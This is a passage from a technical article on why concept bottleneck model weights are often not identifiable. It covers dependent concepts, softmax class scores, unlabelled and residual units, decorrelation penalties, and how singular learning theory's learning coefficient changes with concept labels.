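A linear relation is easy to miss when it involves the intercept, the constant that most linear layers add to their output. Wing colour takes one of several values, and a CBM usually represents it with several yes-or-no concepts. Hayashi and Sawada (2024) distinguish the two forms, treating wing colour as a categorical concept and whether the wing is black as a binary one.

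Suppose every bird's wings are black, brown or white, and exactly one of the three concepts equals 1. Their sum is then always 1. For an output with intercept $a_0$ and any number t,

$$a_0+a_1c_1+a_2c_2+a_3c_3=(a_0-t)+(a_1+t)c_1+(a_2+t)c_2+(a_3+t)c_3 ,$$

because the additional terms sum to $-t+t(c_1+c_2+c_3)=0$. This is the fault of the total damage score again, with the intercept as the weight of a concept that always equals 1.

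Suppose the output is a bird's size, with intercept 0 and weights of 3 for black wings, 1 for brown and 0 for white. An intercept of 3 with weights of 0, −2 and −3 gives the same predictions of 3, 1 and 0. Black wings appear to add to the predicted size under the original weights, but under the alternative they appear to have no effect and white wings appear to reduce it. The data determine only the comparisons between colours, such as the difference of 2 between black and brown.

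Statisticians usually handle this by omitting one category. If they omit white, its weight is zero by definition, and each remaining weight compares a colour with white. This makes the weights unique, but their values depend on which colour the researcher omitted, so a reader needs to know which one it was.

Each further attribute of this kind adds a free direction to the weights for every output. Removing the intercept makes the weights unique only if there is a single such attribute. If wing colour and beak shape each take exactly one of several values, the colour concepts and the shape concepts both sum to 1, so adding t to every colour weight and subtracting t from every shape weight leaves the output unchanged.

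The relation is exact when the label layer receives the recorded zeros and ones, as in independent training, or probabilities that sum to 1. It may not hold in a jointly trained bird model that passes logits to the label layer, because three logits need not sum to a constant. Hayashi and Sawada's theorem for yes-or-no concepts assumes that concepts are not exclusive. Their model treats the concepts as independent given the image, so it assigns some probability to wings that are both wholly black and wholly white. Mutually exclusive colours therefore violate the theorem's assumption that the model can represent the true distribution.

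### Class labels determine only differences

When the label is a class, such as a bird species, the network computes a score $s_i$ for each class i and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s=ABx .$$

Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Adding the same list v of K numbers to every row of A raises each score by v·Bx, which varies between images but is the same for every class, so the probabilities again do not change. Concept labels do not prevent this change to A, because it does not change B.

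The data can therefore determine only the difference between two classes' weights on a concept, not the weights themselves. For this reason, Hayashi and Sawada keep only M − 1 of the M rows of A in the proof of their extension to class labels. This amounts to setting the last class's weights to zero and reading each remaining weight as a comparison with that class. The data determine all (M − 1)K comparisons if $B_0$ has rank K, but only $(M-1)\operatorname{rank}B_0$ independent quantities if its rank is lower.

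A CBM that classifies knees as healthy, mildly arthritic or severely arthritic has three weights on bone spurs, one for each class. The sets of weights below all give identical probabilities.

| Version | Healthy | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy class set to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Severe class set to zero | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | −1 | 0 | 2 |

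The weight for mild arthritis is positive, negative or zero depending on the version, so neither its sign nor a value of zero has meaning in isolation. In all four versions, an extra unit of spur favours severe over mild arthritis by 2 and mild arthritis over a healthy knee by 1.

A penalty on the label layer therefore affects the weights even when it hardly changes the predictions. With a squared-norm penalty of any strength, the best weights on each concept average to zero over the classes, because any other average would increase the penalty without improving the fit. With an absolute-value penalty, zero is a median of the best weights on each concept. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent leaves each concept's average weight at its random initial value, because the gradient of the label loss always sums to zero over the classes.

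If the polyp classifier by Ji and colleagues uses a softmax, as is usual for three exclusive classes, the data determine at most 124 independent comparisons between classes, not all 186 weights. The finding that pale surfaces count towards sessile serrated lesions is therefore better stated as pale surfaces favouring that class over another. A network that distinguishes two classes with a single sigmoid output avoids this ambiguity because its one score already represents the difference between them.

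### Classes that the concepts separate perfectly

Even the differences between classes can fail to have finite best-fitting values. Suppose every crow in the training data has black wings and every gull has white ones. Let the score for crow exceed the score for gull by a/2 when the wings are black and fall short of it by a/2 when they are white. The model then gives every training bird's correct species the probability

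$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a/2}} .$$

This is about 0.993 at a = 10 and 0.99995 at a = 20. Any increase in a improves the fit, so no finite weight maximizes the likelihood. The same happens whenever some weights give the correct class the highest score on every training example, because doubling those weights always raises the likelihood.

The original bird task has this problem under independent training if the label layer has an intercept. Koh and colleagues set the attribute labels by species, so the layer sees one list of zeros and ones, $c_s$, for each species s. Write $|c_s|$ for the number of ones in that list, and give species s the score

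$$2\,c_s\cdot c-|c_s| .$$

For a bird with attributes c, this score equals the number of ones in c minus the number of attributes on which c and $c_s$ differ. The number of ones in c is the same for every species and cancels in the softmax, so the species whose list is closest to the bird's scores highest. If no two species have the same list, every training bird's correct species scores at least 1 higher than any other. Multiplying all weights and intercepts by a growing factor then pushes the probability of each bird's correct species towards 1.

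If two species have the same attributes, no linear layer can tell them apart, but the same multiplication still improves the fit for the others. A finite maximum would exist only if all species had the same attributes.

The likelihood does not determine the relative sizes of the weights in this case either. Because the correct species scores highest by a definite margin, any small enough change to the weights still separates the species, and scaling up the changed weights also drives the correct probabilities towards 1. The published weights therefore depend on the optimizer, any penalty and when the researcher stopped training. When the concept values are fixed, a squared-norm penalty on the label layer, including its intercept, gives unique finite weights even with linearly dependent concepts or a softmax, but their size then depends on the strength of the penalty.

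Hayashi and Sawada's theorem does not cover this situation. Their proof for class labels assumes that every class has a true probability strictly between 0 and 1, which is true whenever the true weights are finite. Under that assumption, unlimited data would include birds of every species for each combination of attributes, so the species could not be perfectly separated. A small sample can still be separable by chance. But in the bird data, the separation results from how the researchers assigned the labels, so more photographs of the same species would not remove it.

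Sequential and joint training pass predicted logits to the label layer, and these vary between photographs of the same species. If this variation makes the species overlap, the likelihood can have a maximum at finite weights. If the predicted concepts still separate the training photographs perfectly, no finite weights maximize the likelihood for those predictions, and the weights keep growing as long as training continues without a penalty.

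## When some bottleneck units have no labels

A list of named concepts rarely covers everything in the input that helps to predict the label. If radiologists score only bone spurs, a CBM cannot use joint-space narrowing, however clearly the X-ray shows it. Many researchers therefore add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, which learn to encode other information that helps to predict the label. These units usually recover much of the lost accuracy, but they make the weights on the named concepts ambiguous again.

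Li, Mamouei and colleagues (2022) introduced the partial CBM, in which only some bottleneck units have labels, in *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions*. They used the health records of almost two million UK patients to predict heart failure. In one experiment, the bottleneck had three diagnoses (atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes) and six unlabelled binary units. The model ranked patients by risk almost as well as a network without a bottleneck (area under the ROC curve of 0.95 versus 0.96, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

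Sawada and Nakamura (2022) proposed CBM-AUC in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* and applied the idea to bird species. With 144 unlabelled units beside the usual 112 attributes, CBM-AUC misclassified 17.7% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for their ordinary CBM.

A post-hoc CBM starts from a trained network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, froze such a network, computed each concept's score as a linear function of its final features, and fitted a sparse linear label layer to the scores. They also added a second linear predictor, the residual, that takes all the features directly as input. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the model reached 52.0% accuracy with 170 concepts alone. Adding the residual raised this to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%.

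Language models now use the same design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with over 33,000 named concepts, three times as many unlabelled ones, and a residual for whatever the concepts don't capture.

### The remaining symmetry

Suppose a linear bottleneck has $H_1$ unlabelled units, with matrices $A_1$ and $B_1$, and $H_2$ labelled units, with matrices $A_2$ and $B_2$. Then

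$$y = A_1B_1x + A_2B_2x, \qquad c = B_2x .$$

Hayashi and Sawada use this model to bound the generalization error of partial CBMs. The concept labels fix $B_2$, but no label refers to $B_1$. Choose any invertible $H_1$ by $H_1$ matrix Q and any $H_1$ by $H_2$ matrix P, keep $B_2$, and replace the other three matrices by

$$B_1' = QB_1 + PB_2, \qquad A_1' = A_1Q^{-1}, \qquad A_2' = A_2 - A_1Q^{-1}P .$$

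The predicted concepts do not change, and neither does any predicted label, because

$$A_1Q^{-1}(QB_1+PB_2) + (A_2 - A_1Q^{-1}P)B_2 = A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 .$$

Q mixes the unlabelled units with one another, as G did in the model without labels. P adds multiples of the named concepts to the unlabelled units, and the label layer's weights on the named concepts change to compensate.

Applying two such changes in a row gives another change of the same form, so the changes form a group. Q has $H_1^2$ free entries and P has $H_1H_2$, so the group has dimension $H_1(H_1+H_2)$. This is K² when no units are labelled, as before, and zero when all of them are. A linear bird model with 144 unlabelled and 112 labelled units would have 36,864 free dimensions.

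No other changes preserve the fit if the inputs vary in every direction, the rows of B are linearly independent and $A_1$ has rank $H_1$. Take any other exact fit, and consider the inputs for which every named concept is zero. On these inputs $A_1'B_1'x = A_1B_1x$, and $B_1x$ can take any value. The columns of $A_1'$ must therefore span the same space as those of $A_1$, so $A_1' = A_1Q^{-1}$ for some invertible Q. Over all inputs, the equality of the predictions then becomes

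$$A_1(Q^{-1}B_1' - B_1) = (A_2 - A_2')B_2 .$$

Since the columns of $A_1$ are linearly independent, $Q^{-1}B_1' - B_1$ equals some matrix times $B_2$. Hence $B_1' = QB_1 + PB_2$ for some matrix $P$, and the formula for $A_2'$ follows.

### A single output

In the knee example with severity $2x_1 + x_2$, radiologists might label only the bone spurs. The unlabelled unit could then hold joint-space narrowing with weight 1, while the weight on spurs is 2. With Q = 1 and P = 3, the unlabelled unit instead holds narrowing plus three times the spurs score, and the weight on spurs becomes 2 − 3 = −1. For the knee that scores 1 for spurs and 3 for narrowing, the unlabelled unit equals 6, so the predicted severity is 6 − 1 = 5, as before.

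The concept unit still matches the radiologist's score exactly, but its weight has changed sign because narrowing must now fall by 3 to keep the unlabelled unit fixed when spurs rise by 1.

With one output, P is a list of $H_2$ numbers that the data do not restrict. A single unlabelled unit with nonzero weight therefore lets the named concepts' weights take any combination of values.

Even a complete concept list does not guarantee identifiable weights. If severity were $2x_1$, the unlabelled unit would have nothing to add, and its true weight would be 0. The group would then leave the weight on spurs unchanged, but it does not reach every exact fit. The unlabelled unit could copy the spurs score and take a weight of $t$, leaving $2 - t$ for the labelled unit. At $t = 2$, the labelled spurs unit has weight zero, although spurs alone determine severity.

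### More outputs than unlabelled units

With several outputs, some information about $A_2$ can still be identifiable. The change in $A_2$ is $-A_1Q^{-1}P$, so each column of this change is a combination of the columns of $A_1$. If w is a list of M numbers with $wA_1 = 0$, then $wA_2$ does not change. When the conditions above hold, there are M − $H_1$ independent such lists, and each determines one number for every named concept, which is that concept's entry in $wA_2$.

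Suppose the knee model also predicts a pain score equal to $x_1 + 2x_2$. The weights on narrowing, the unlabelled unit, are 1 for severity and 2 for pain, and the weights on spurs are 2 and 1. Twice the severity minus the pain score is $2(2x_1+x_2)-(x_1+2x_2)=3x_1$, which does not involve narrowing. The data therefore fix twice the severity weight on spurs minus the pain weight on spurs at 3. The change with $P = 3$ turns these two weights into −1 and −5, and $2(-1)-(-5)$ is still 3.

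A single superfluous unlabelled unit removes all such information. That unit can copy any combination of the named concepts and contribute to the outputs in any proportion, so no combination of the entries of $A_2$ stays fixed. Researchers who include many unlabelled units to protect accuracy are likely to have at least one superfluous unit.

### The same freedom in three trained models

In CBM-AUC, a second network computes a separate set of concept weights for each image, so the model is not quite linear. The same freedom remains, because if G changes the concept values to Gc, the second network can multiply its weights by the inverse of G and leave the product of weights and concept values unchanged. Sawada and Nakamura train with a penalty that keeps the weights stable under small changes to the concepts, but G cancels in that penalty too. Their sparsity rule restricts G more. It sets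 the smaller half of the unlabelled units to zero in each image, and a unit that absorbs a named concept is generally no longer zero where the rule requires it.

The heart-failure model has no concept weights because its label network has three layers. Li and colleagues instead fix the six unlabelled units, which sort the patients into groups, and change a diagnosis within a group. This can fail with a single unlabelled unit. Suppose the predicted risk is 2% for younger patients without hypertension and 4% for those with it, and 10% and 20% for older patients. If the unit records the age group, hypertension doubles the risk in both groups.

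Now suppose the unit flips its value whenever a patient has hypertension. One group then contains younger patients without hypertension and older patients with it, so hypertension appears to multiply the risk by ten in that group. In the other group, it appears to cut the risk from 10% to 4%. The label network can still give every patient the same risk as before.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnoses and the unlabelled units are not independent, and they insist on checking how many patients in a group have each combination of diagnoses. Both groups in this example contain patients with and without hypertension, so they could pass the check.

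Steerling-8B computes a hidden state h, a weighted sum $\hat k$ of vectors for the named concepts and a weighted sum $\hat u$ of vectors for the unlabelled ones. It defines the residual as $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ and passes $\hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$, which always equals h, to the output layer. Changing a named concept's vector therefore changes that concept's calculated contribution to every word the model might produce, but the residual offsets the change and the predictions stay the same.

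The training procedure ties these vectors to the predictions. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training and sometimes substitute annotated concepts for predicted ones. They considered removing the residual altogether but kept it because the loss of capability was too large. By their measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. That figure combines named and unlabelled concepts, so it does not show how much the named ones contribute.

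### Making the unlabelled units uncorrelated with the concepts

A common remedy is to require the unlabelled units to be uncorrelated with the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues penalize the covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, and let the penalty update only the unlabelled side. They argue that attribution requires exactly this kind of linear independence, since otherwise the same information could count towards both the named concepts and the unlabelled units. Their penalty does not cover the residual, and it rose sharply in the final third of pretraining. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a stricter version, in which adversarial training removes concept-related information from the unlabelled pathway.

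In the linear model, the requirement does make the named weights unique. Assume that the inputs have mean zero. Write $\Sigma_{12}$ for the covariances between unlabelled units and named concepts, and $\Sigma_{22}$ for those among the named concepts, and let $\Sigma_{22}$ be invertible. A change by Q and P turns $\Sigma_{12}$ into $Q\Sigma_{12} + P\Sigma_{22}$, which is zero only if $P = -Q\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}$. The weights on the named concepts are then

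$$A_2' = A_2 + A_1\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1} .$$

Q has dropped out, so every exact fit gives the same coefficients $A_2'$. They are also the coefficients from regressing the outputs on the named concepts alone.

Suppose that spurs and narrowing each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The weight on spurs becomes 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, and the unlabelled unit holds narrowing minus 0.6 times spurs. Part of narrowing varies with spurs, and the requirement assigns that part to the named concept.

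The opposite choice would fit the data equally well. If we trained the unlabelled unit first, with the label layer ignoring spurs, the unit would learn severity itself, and the best weight on spurs would be 0. Both models make the same predictions, so the data give no reason to choose 2.6 over 0, and the preference for the named concepts is a convention.

The convention may match a causal effect, but only by luck. If spurs cause narrowing and nothing else links the two, adding one unit of spur adds 0.6 units of narrowing, and severity rises by 2.6. If narrowing causes spurs, adding one unit of spur doesn't change narrowing, and severity rises by 2. Both causal structures can produce exactly the same X-rays, concept labels and severity grades, so a penalty computed from these data gives 2.6 in either case.

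### What decorrelation did in trained networks

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested whether models with a residual use their concepts. They replaced an image's predicted concepts with those of another image, and separately replaced its residual with arbitrary values. For CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad categories of five classes each. For the bird images, they were the cleaned attributes that fully determine the species. The table gives the accuracies.

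| Data and training | Unchanged | Wrong concepts | Wrong residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no penalty | 79% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, correlation penalty | 79% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds, mutual-information penalty | 76% | 19% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 60% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, correlation penalty | 60% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, mutual-information penalty | 60% | 8% | 11% |

Without a penalty, the bird model hardly used its concepts, even though the concept list was complete. This is the case in which an unlabelled unit copies a named concept. The correlation penalty helped somewhat on the birds and made no difference on CIFAR-100. Zabounidis and colleagues' printed formula for the penalty leaves out the covariance between each concept and the residual unit with the same index. If their code does the same, that may partly explain why the penalty helped so little.

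A residual can also classify the images on its own while having zero correlation with every concept. For example, each of the 20 categories could have two residual units of its own. This takes 40 units, and the largest models in the study had 64. For an image in a given category, that category's two units hold the coordinates of one corner of a regular pentagon centred on zero, with one corner for each of the five classes, and all other residual units are zero. The corners average to zero and the classes are equally common, so no residual unit correlates with any category. A linear layer can still identify the exact class from the residual by giving each class a score that is highest at its own corner.

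This is consistent with the formula for $A_2'$, which takes the output scores as given. When the bottleneck separates the classes perfectly, the scores themselves are undetermined.

The mutual-information penalty also targets nonlinear dependence. It would penalize the pentagon arrangement, because the category can be inferred from which pair of units is in use. Under this penalty, the CIFAR-100 model with a wrong residual scored 11%, the same as a model without a residual. This result would be expected if the residual held only information that the categories omit.

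### Fitting the residual last

Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty by training in two stages. They first fit the weights on the concept scores, then freeze them and fit the residual. They point out that one can drop the residual afterwards without affecting the concepts' contributions.

In this model, the order of fitting determines the concept weights. The concept scores and the residual are both linear functions of the same features, so the residual can exactly offset any change to the concept weights. The final predictions would fit equally well with every concept weight set to zero.

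Fitting the residual last gives the same answer as forbidding it to correlate with the named concepts, provided the outputs are real-valued, the loss is squared error and the weights are not penalized. In the knee example, regressing severity on spurs alone gives spurs a weight of 2.6. The residual then fits what remains, which is narrowing minus 0.6 times spurs. Fitting in this order assigns the shared variation to the named concept, as the correlation rule does, and provides no more evidence about causes than that rule.

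For class labels, the two conventions can disagree even when the named concept and the missing information are independent. Suppose the log-odds of a severe knee are −1 + 2c + 3u, where c is 1 if the knee has definite spurs and 0 otherwise, and u is an unrecorded finding that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Since u is independent of c, requiring an uncorrelated residual gives c a weight of 2. A model fitted to c alone averages over u and assigns a probability of about 0.45 without spurs and 0.55 with them. Its weight on c is the difference in log-odds between these two cases, which is only about 0.41.

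If we freeze that weight and then add a residual, the residual supplies the missing 1.59c as well as 3u. The complete model predicts perfectly, but the residual now contains most of the contribution of spurs and correlates with c. Yuksekgonul and colleagues classify with a softmax in most of their tasks and penalize the concept weights, so their weights may differ from those of a model with an uncorrelated residual.

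They report that the residual changed predictions only where the concepts alone had been wrong, and that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Agreement between predictions made with and without the residual is useful to know, but it does not show how large any weight is.

### Letting the residual respond to a correction

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately keep the correlation between the named concepts and the residual. Their model describes both with a joint normal distribution whose covariance depends on the image. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates the residual to its most likely values given the correction. They want the residual units to correlate with the concepts without duplicating them.

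In a linear version with one fixed covariance, correcting the spurs score upwards by 1 raises the expected narrowing by 0.6, so the predicted severity rises by 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. This is again $A_2 + A_1\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}$, and no choice of Q and P changes it. The data determine how much severity differs on average between knees with different spurs scores, but not how a partial CBM divides that difference between a named weight and an unlabelled unit.

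This kind of response makes sense when the user corrects a misreading, because the knee has not changed and spurs worse than the model predicted are evidence of more narrowing. Surgically removing a spur changes the knee, and the covariance does not show whether the joint space would change as a result.

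## How identifiability changes Bayesian generalization error

Free directions in the parameters do not affect how well a model can fit, but they do affect how quickly its predictions improve as data accumulate. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures this effect for Bayesian training. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the parameters, updates it on n training examples, and predicts by averaging the model over the resulting posterior distribution. The generalization error $G_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction. Its expected value is

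$$E[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} - \frac{m-1}{n\log n} + \dots$$

The learning coefficient λ sets the leading term, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction.

### Regular and singular models

In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, Watanabe (2024) calls a true distribution regular for a model if a single parameter setting minimizes the divergence and the matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite, so that the divergence curves upwards in every direction. Otherwise, the distribution is singular. For a model with d parameters, λ is d/2 in the regular case. In the singular case, λ is at most d/2, provided the prior gives positive density to every parameter setting that fits exactly.

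Hayashi and Sawada define a regular model as an identifiable one, but identifiability alone is not quite enough for regularity. For example, a model that predicts a³ plus noise of variance 1 is identifiable because the distribution determines a. But if the true value of a is 0, the divergence is a⁶/2, which has no curvature at its minimum, and λ is 1/6 instead of the regular value of 1/2.

### The volume of near-optimal parameters

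Let V(t) be the prior probability of the parameters whose divergence from the truth is below t. For small t, V(t) shrinks like $t^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model, the divergence grows like the squared distance from the true parameter, so the parameters with divergence below t fill a small ellipsoid with radii proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to $t^{d/2}$, which gives λ = d/2.

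The model y = abx has two parameters, a and b. If their true product is 2, the near-optimal parameters form a strip along the hyperbola ab = 2. As t shrinks, the strip's width shrinks in proportion to √t but its length stays the same, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. If the true product is 0, the near-optimal region surrounds both axes and bulges where they cross. Its area is proportional to √t·log(1/t), so λ is still 1/2, but m is 2.

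The volume determines the error through the average likelihood of the data over the prior. After n examples, only parameters with a divergence below roughly 1/n still have a likelihood comparable to the true distribution's, and they make up about $n^{-\lambda}$ of the prior. The average likelihood is therefore smaller than the true distribution's by about that factor, so the gap between their logarithms is about λ log n. The expected generalization error equals the increase in this gap when one more example is added, λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n.

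### Coefficients with and without labels

*Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) derives the exact coefficient for the unlabelled linear network. In the table, r is the rank of the true product $A_0B_0$.

| Condition | λ |
|---|---|
| N + K < M + r | ½[KN + r(M − K)] |
| M + K < N + r | ½[KM + r(N − K)] |
| M + N < K + r | ½MN |
| None of these, M + N + K + r even | ⅛[2(K + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (K + r)²] |
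| None of these, M + N + K + r odd | The same plus ⅛, with m = 2 |

In all five rows, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the fibre's largest piece. The knee example with two unlabelled units and one output has six parameters and a four-dimensional fibre, so λ = 1. Adding the pain score that is always twice the severity gives eight parameters and a fibre made of two four-dimensional sheets that meet, so λ = 2 and m = 2.

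In other models, counting dimensions sometimes gives only an upper bound on λ. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, explains that λ is the smallest of the local values along the fibre. If the exact fits near one point extend in some of the coordinate directions, λ is at most half the number of remaining coordinates.

For the fully labelled linear CBM, Hayashi and Sawada obtain

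$$\lambda=\frac{(M+N)K}{2},$$

which is half the number of parameters. With class labels, one row of A is redundant, and they obtain (M + N − 1)K/2. Replacing real-valued concepts by yes-or-no concepts does not change either value, and neither does the choice of γ, provided it is positive. Both values require $B_0$ to have rank K.

### The value for dependent concepts

When the true concepts are linearly dependent, λ is smaller. Write β for B − $B_0$. Then

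$$AB-A_0B_0=(A-A_0)B_0+A\beta .$$

The concept term of the divergence is proportional to ‖β‖². Since the entries of A are bounded, ‖Aβ‖² is at most a constant times ‖β‖², so dropping Aβ changes the divergence by no more than a constant factor, which has no effect on λ. This leaves

$$\|(A-A_0)B_0\|^2+\|\beta\|^2 .$$

The second term contains KN independent squares. In the first term, each of the M rows of A contributes rank $B_0$ independent squares, because $B_0$ cancels every other change to that row. Each square contributes 1/2 to λ, so

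$$\lambda=\frac{KN+M\,\operatorname{rank}B_0}{2},\qquad m=1 .$$

At full rank, this equals the value Hayashi and Sawada give. The calculation also shows that the divergence at full rank curves upwards in every direction. A regular model must have this property as well as a unique minimum.

For the knee with spurs, narrowing and total damage, λ is (3·2 + 1·2)/2 = 4, not 4.5. Without the total damage score, λ is 3. Adding the score raises λ by 1 because the model must learn two more coefficients to predict it. The additional concept weight does not raise λ further because no prediction depends on its value.

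### One bottleneck with zero, one or two labels

In an example with five inputs, four outputs and two bottleneck units, where all true matrices have full rank, the model has (4 + 5)·2 = 18 parameters.

With no labels, the second row of the table applies, and λ = ½(2·4 + 2·3) = 7. The fibre has four dimensions, and (18 − 4)/2 is also 7. With both units labelled, the fibre is a single point and λ = 9.

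With one labelled unit, the symmetry group has two dimensions, so the count gives (18 − 2)/2 = 8. This value is exact if no other direction is flat. Let small changes α in A and $\beta_1$ in $B_1$ leave every prediction the same to first order. The labelled row of B cannot change, so

$$\alpha B+A_1\beta_1=0 .$$

Because the rows of B are linearly independent, α must equal $A_1X$ for some matrix X, and then $\beta_1=-XB$. X has one row and two columns here, so there are two flat directions, the same number as the group has. In general, with $H_1$ unlabelled units out of K, the full-rank coefficient is

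$$\lambda=\frac{K(M+N-H_1)}{2}.$$

The published result is an upper bound. Hayashi and Sawada prove that the coefficient of a partial CBM with $H_2$ labelled units is at most

$$\lambda_R+\frac{H_2(M+N)}{2},$$

where $\lambda_R$ is the coefficient of an unlabelled network that consists of the $H_1$ unlabelled units alone. In this case $\lambda_R$ is 4, and the bound is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5.

At full rank, the bound is too high by $H_1H_2/2$ because Hayashi and Sawada's proof replaces the divergence with a larger one, which is zero only if $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$ each match their true values. The data constrain only the sum of these two products, which leaves $H_1H_2$ more directions free than the larger divergence does. The bound still holds when the named concepts are dependent, because dependence only lowers the true coefficient.

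### Whether fewer concept labels improve prediction

The 2024 paper, subtitled "Partial CBM outperforms naive CBM", argues that $\lambda_R$ never exceeds half the number of parameters in the unlabelled part, so removing the labels from some units cannot raise λ. In the example above, λ falls from 9 to 8.

The inequality is correct, but it compares errors on different predictions. The full CBM must predict the label and both concepts, whereas the partial CBM must predict the label and one concept. A model can have a larger total error because it has more to predict. Hayashi and Sawada note that the numbers of observed variables differ, but still suggest using the result to reduce the number of concepts when planning data collection.

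We can compare label predictions by splitting the total error into a label part and a concept part. Suppose the five inputs are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, the concepts are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true outputs are $(x_1, x_2, 0, 0)$. We set γ = 1, so all noise has variance 1. A coefficient measured once, with variance 1/n, then contributes 1/2 to λ.

The label prediction depends on the 4 by 5 matrix AB. A can freely adjust the eight coefficients in the first two columns, and only the outputs measure them. They contribute 4. In the last three columns, a small error in B appears directly in the first two rows, and the other two rows stay at zero to first order. That leaves six coefficients, three for each concept. Without concept labels, the outputs measure each of them once, so they contribute 3, for a total of 7.

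Labelling a concept provides a second, equally precise measurement of three of its five coefficients. This halves their variance, so each contributes 1/4 to the label error instead of 1/2. The model must also predict the concept itself. In that prediction, the same three coefficients contribute 1/4 each and the other two, which only the concept labels measure, contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 1.75.

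| Labelled units | Fibre dimension | λ in total | Label part | Concept part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 6.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The label error falls as the total rises. With 1,000 training examples, the label error is about 0.0070 without concept labels and 0.0055 with both units labelled. For other values of γ, the label part with both units labelled is 4 + 3/(1 + γ), which never exceeds 7. The same ordering holds in other full-rank linear models, because more measurements of the same parameters cannot make a good estimate less precise.

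The 2024 paper cites experiments by Sawada and Nakamura in which partial CBMs beat full ones. Those experiments added unlabelled units to a full set of labelled ones, whereas the theorem keeps the number of units fixed and removes labels. When the named concepts omit relevant information, the full CBM's error approaches a positive constant however much data it receives. Comparing values of λ/n leaves out this constant, which is the main difference between the models.

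Hayashi and Sawada also infer from their bound that training all units together is better than training them in stages, as in independent and sequential CBMs. The larger divergence in their proof corresponds to a model trained on separate observations of what the labelled and unlabelled units contribute to the output. Independent and sequential training have no such data, so little about them follows from the bound.

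### The multitask network

A multitask network predicts the same variables as the full CBM, so comparing the two is fair. The table gives the multitask network's coefficient λ if M is replaced by M + K and K by the number H of hidden units. In the example, λ is 9 with two hidden units, the same as for the CBM, and 10.5 with three. The third unit adds 11 parameters but raises λ by only 1.5, whereas 11 parameters would raise it by 5.5 in a regular model.

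Hayashi and Sawada also list conditions under which the multitask network has the smaller coefficient. They let the true rank $H_0$ of the multitask network vary independently of K. If both models contain the same true distribution, however, the combined outputs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}A_0\\ I\end{pmatrix}B_0x ,$$

and $H_0$ must equal the rank of $B_0$. With linearly independent concepts, $H_0$ is therefore K, and the multitask coefficient is never below (M + N)K/2.

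When concepts are dependent, the multitask network can generalize better than the CBM. If it has exactly $H_0$ hidden units, its coefficient is lower by $(K-H_0)(N-H_0)/2$, because its narrow layer enforces the relation among the concepts, while the CBM estimates each concept separately. This difference is zero for the dimensions stated in Hayashi and Sawada's plots, M = 10 and N = 1. At those dimensions, with three concepts and a true rank of 1, both models have a coefficient of 6.5, whereas the full-rank formula would give the CBM 16.5.

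### Beyond linear networks and Bayesian training

Most CBMs have nonlinear layers, and researchers usually train them by gradient descent to a single parameter setting. According to *Generalization Performance of Subspace Bayes Approach in Linear Neural Networks* (2006), Bayesian estimation generalizes better than maximum likelihood in unidentifiable models, although computing an accurate posterior takes a great deal of computation.

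Suppose a network has two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, two outputs and one unlabelled unit, and the true product is zero. The Bayesian coefficient is 1, so the expected error is about 1/n. Maximum likelihood fits the strongest rank-one pattern in the noise, and its expected error is about 1.79/n. When the true product has full rank, as in the example with five inputs, the two methods have the same leading error.

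Hayashi and Sawada's theory does not cover sequential training either. They assume a fixed prior, but a Bayesian version of sequential training would use the posterior from the concept stage as the prior for the label stage, and that posterior changes with the data.

Work on networks without concept labels has gone further. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) treats deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds bounds for the three-layer case. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for exact values in models with two parameters, so it covers y = abx but not the knee example. For larger networks, researchers can estimate the coefficient by sampling, and *Estimating the Local Learning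 Coefficient at Scale* (2024) supports the accuracy of one such estimator for deep linear networks.

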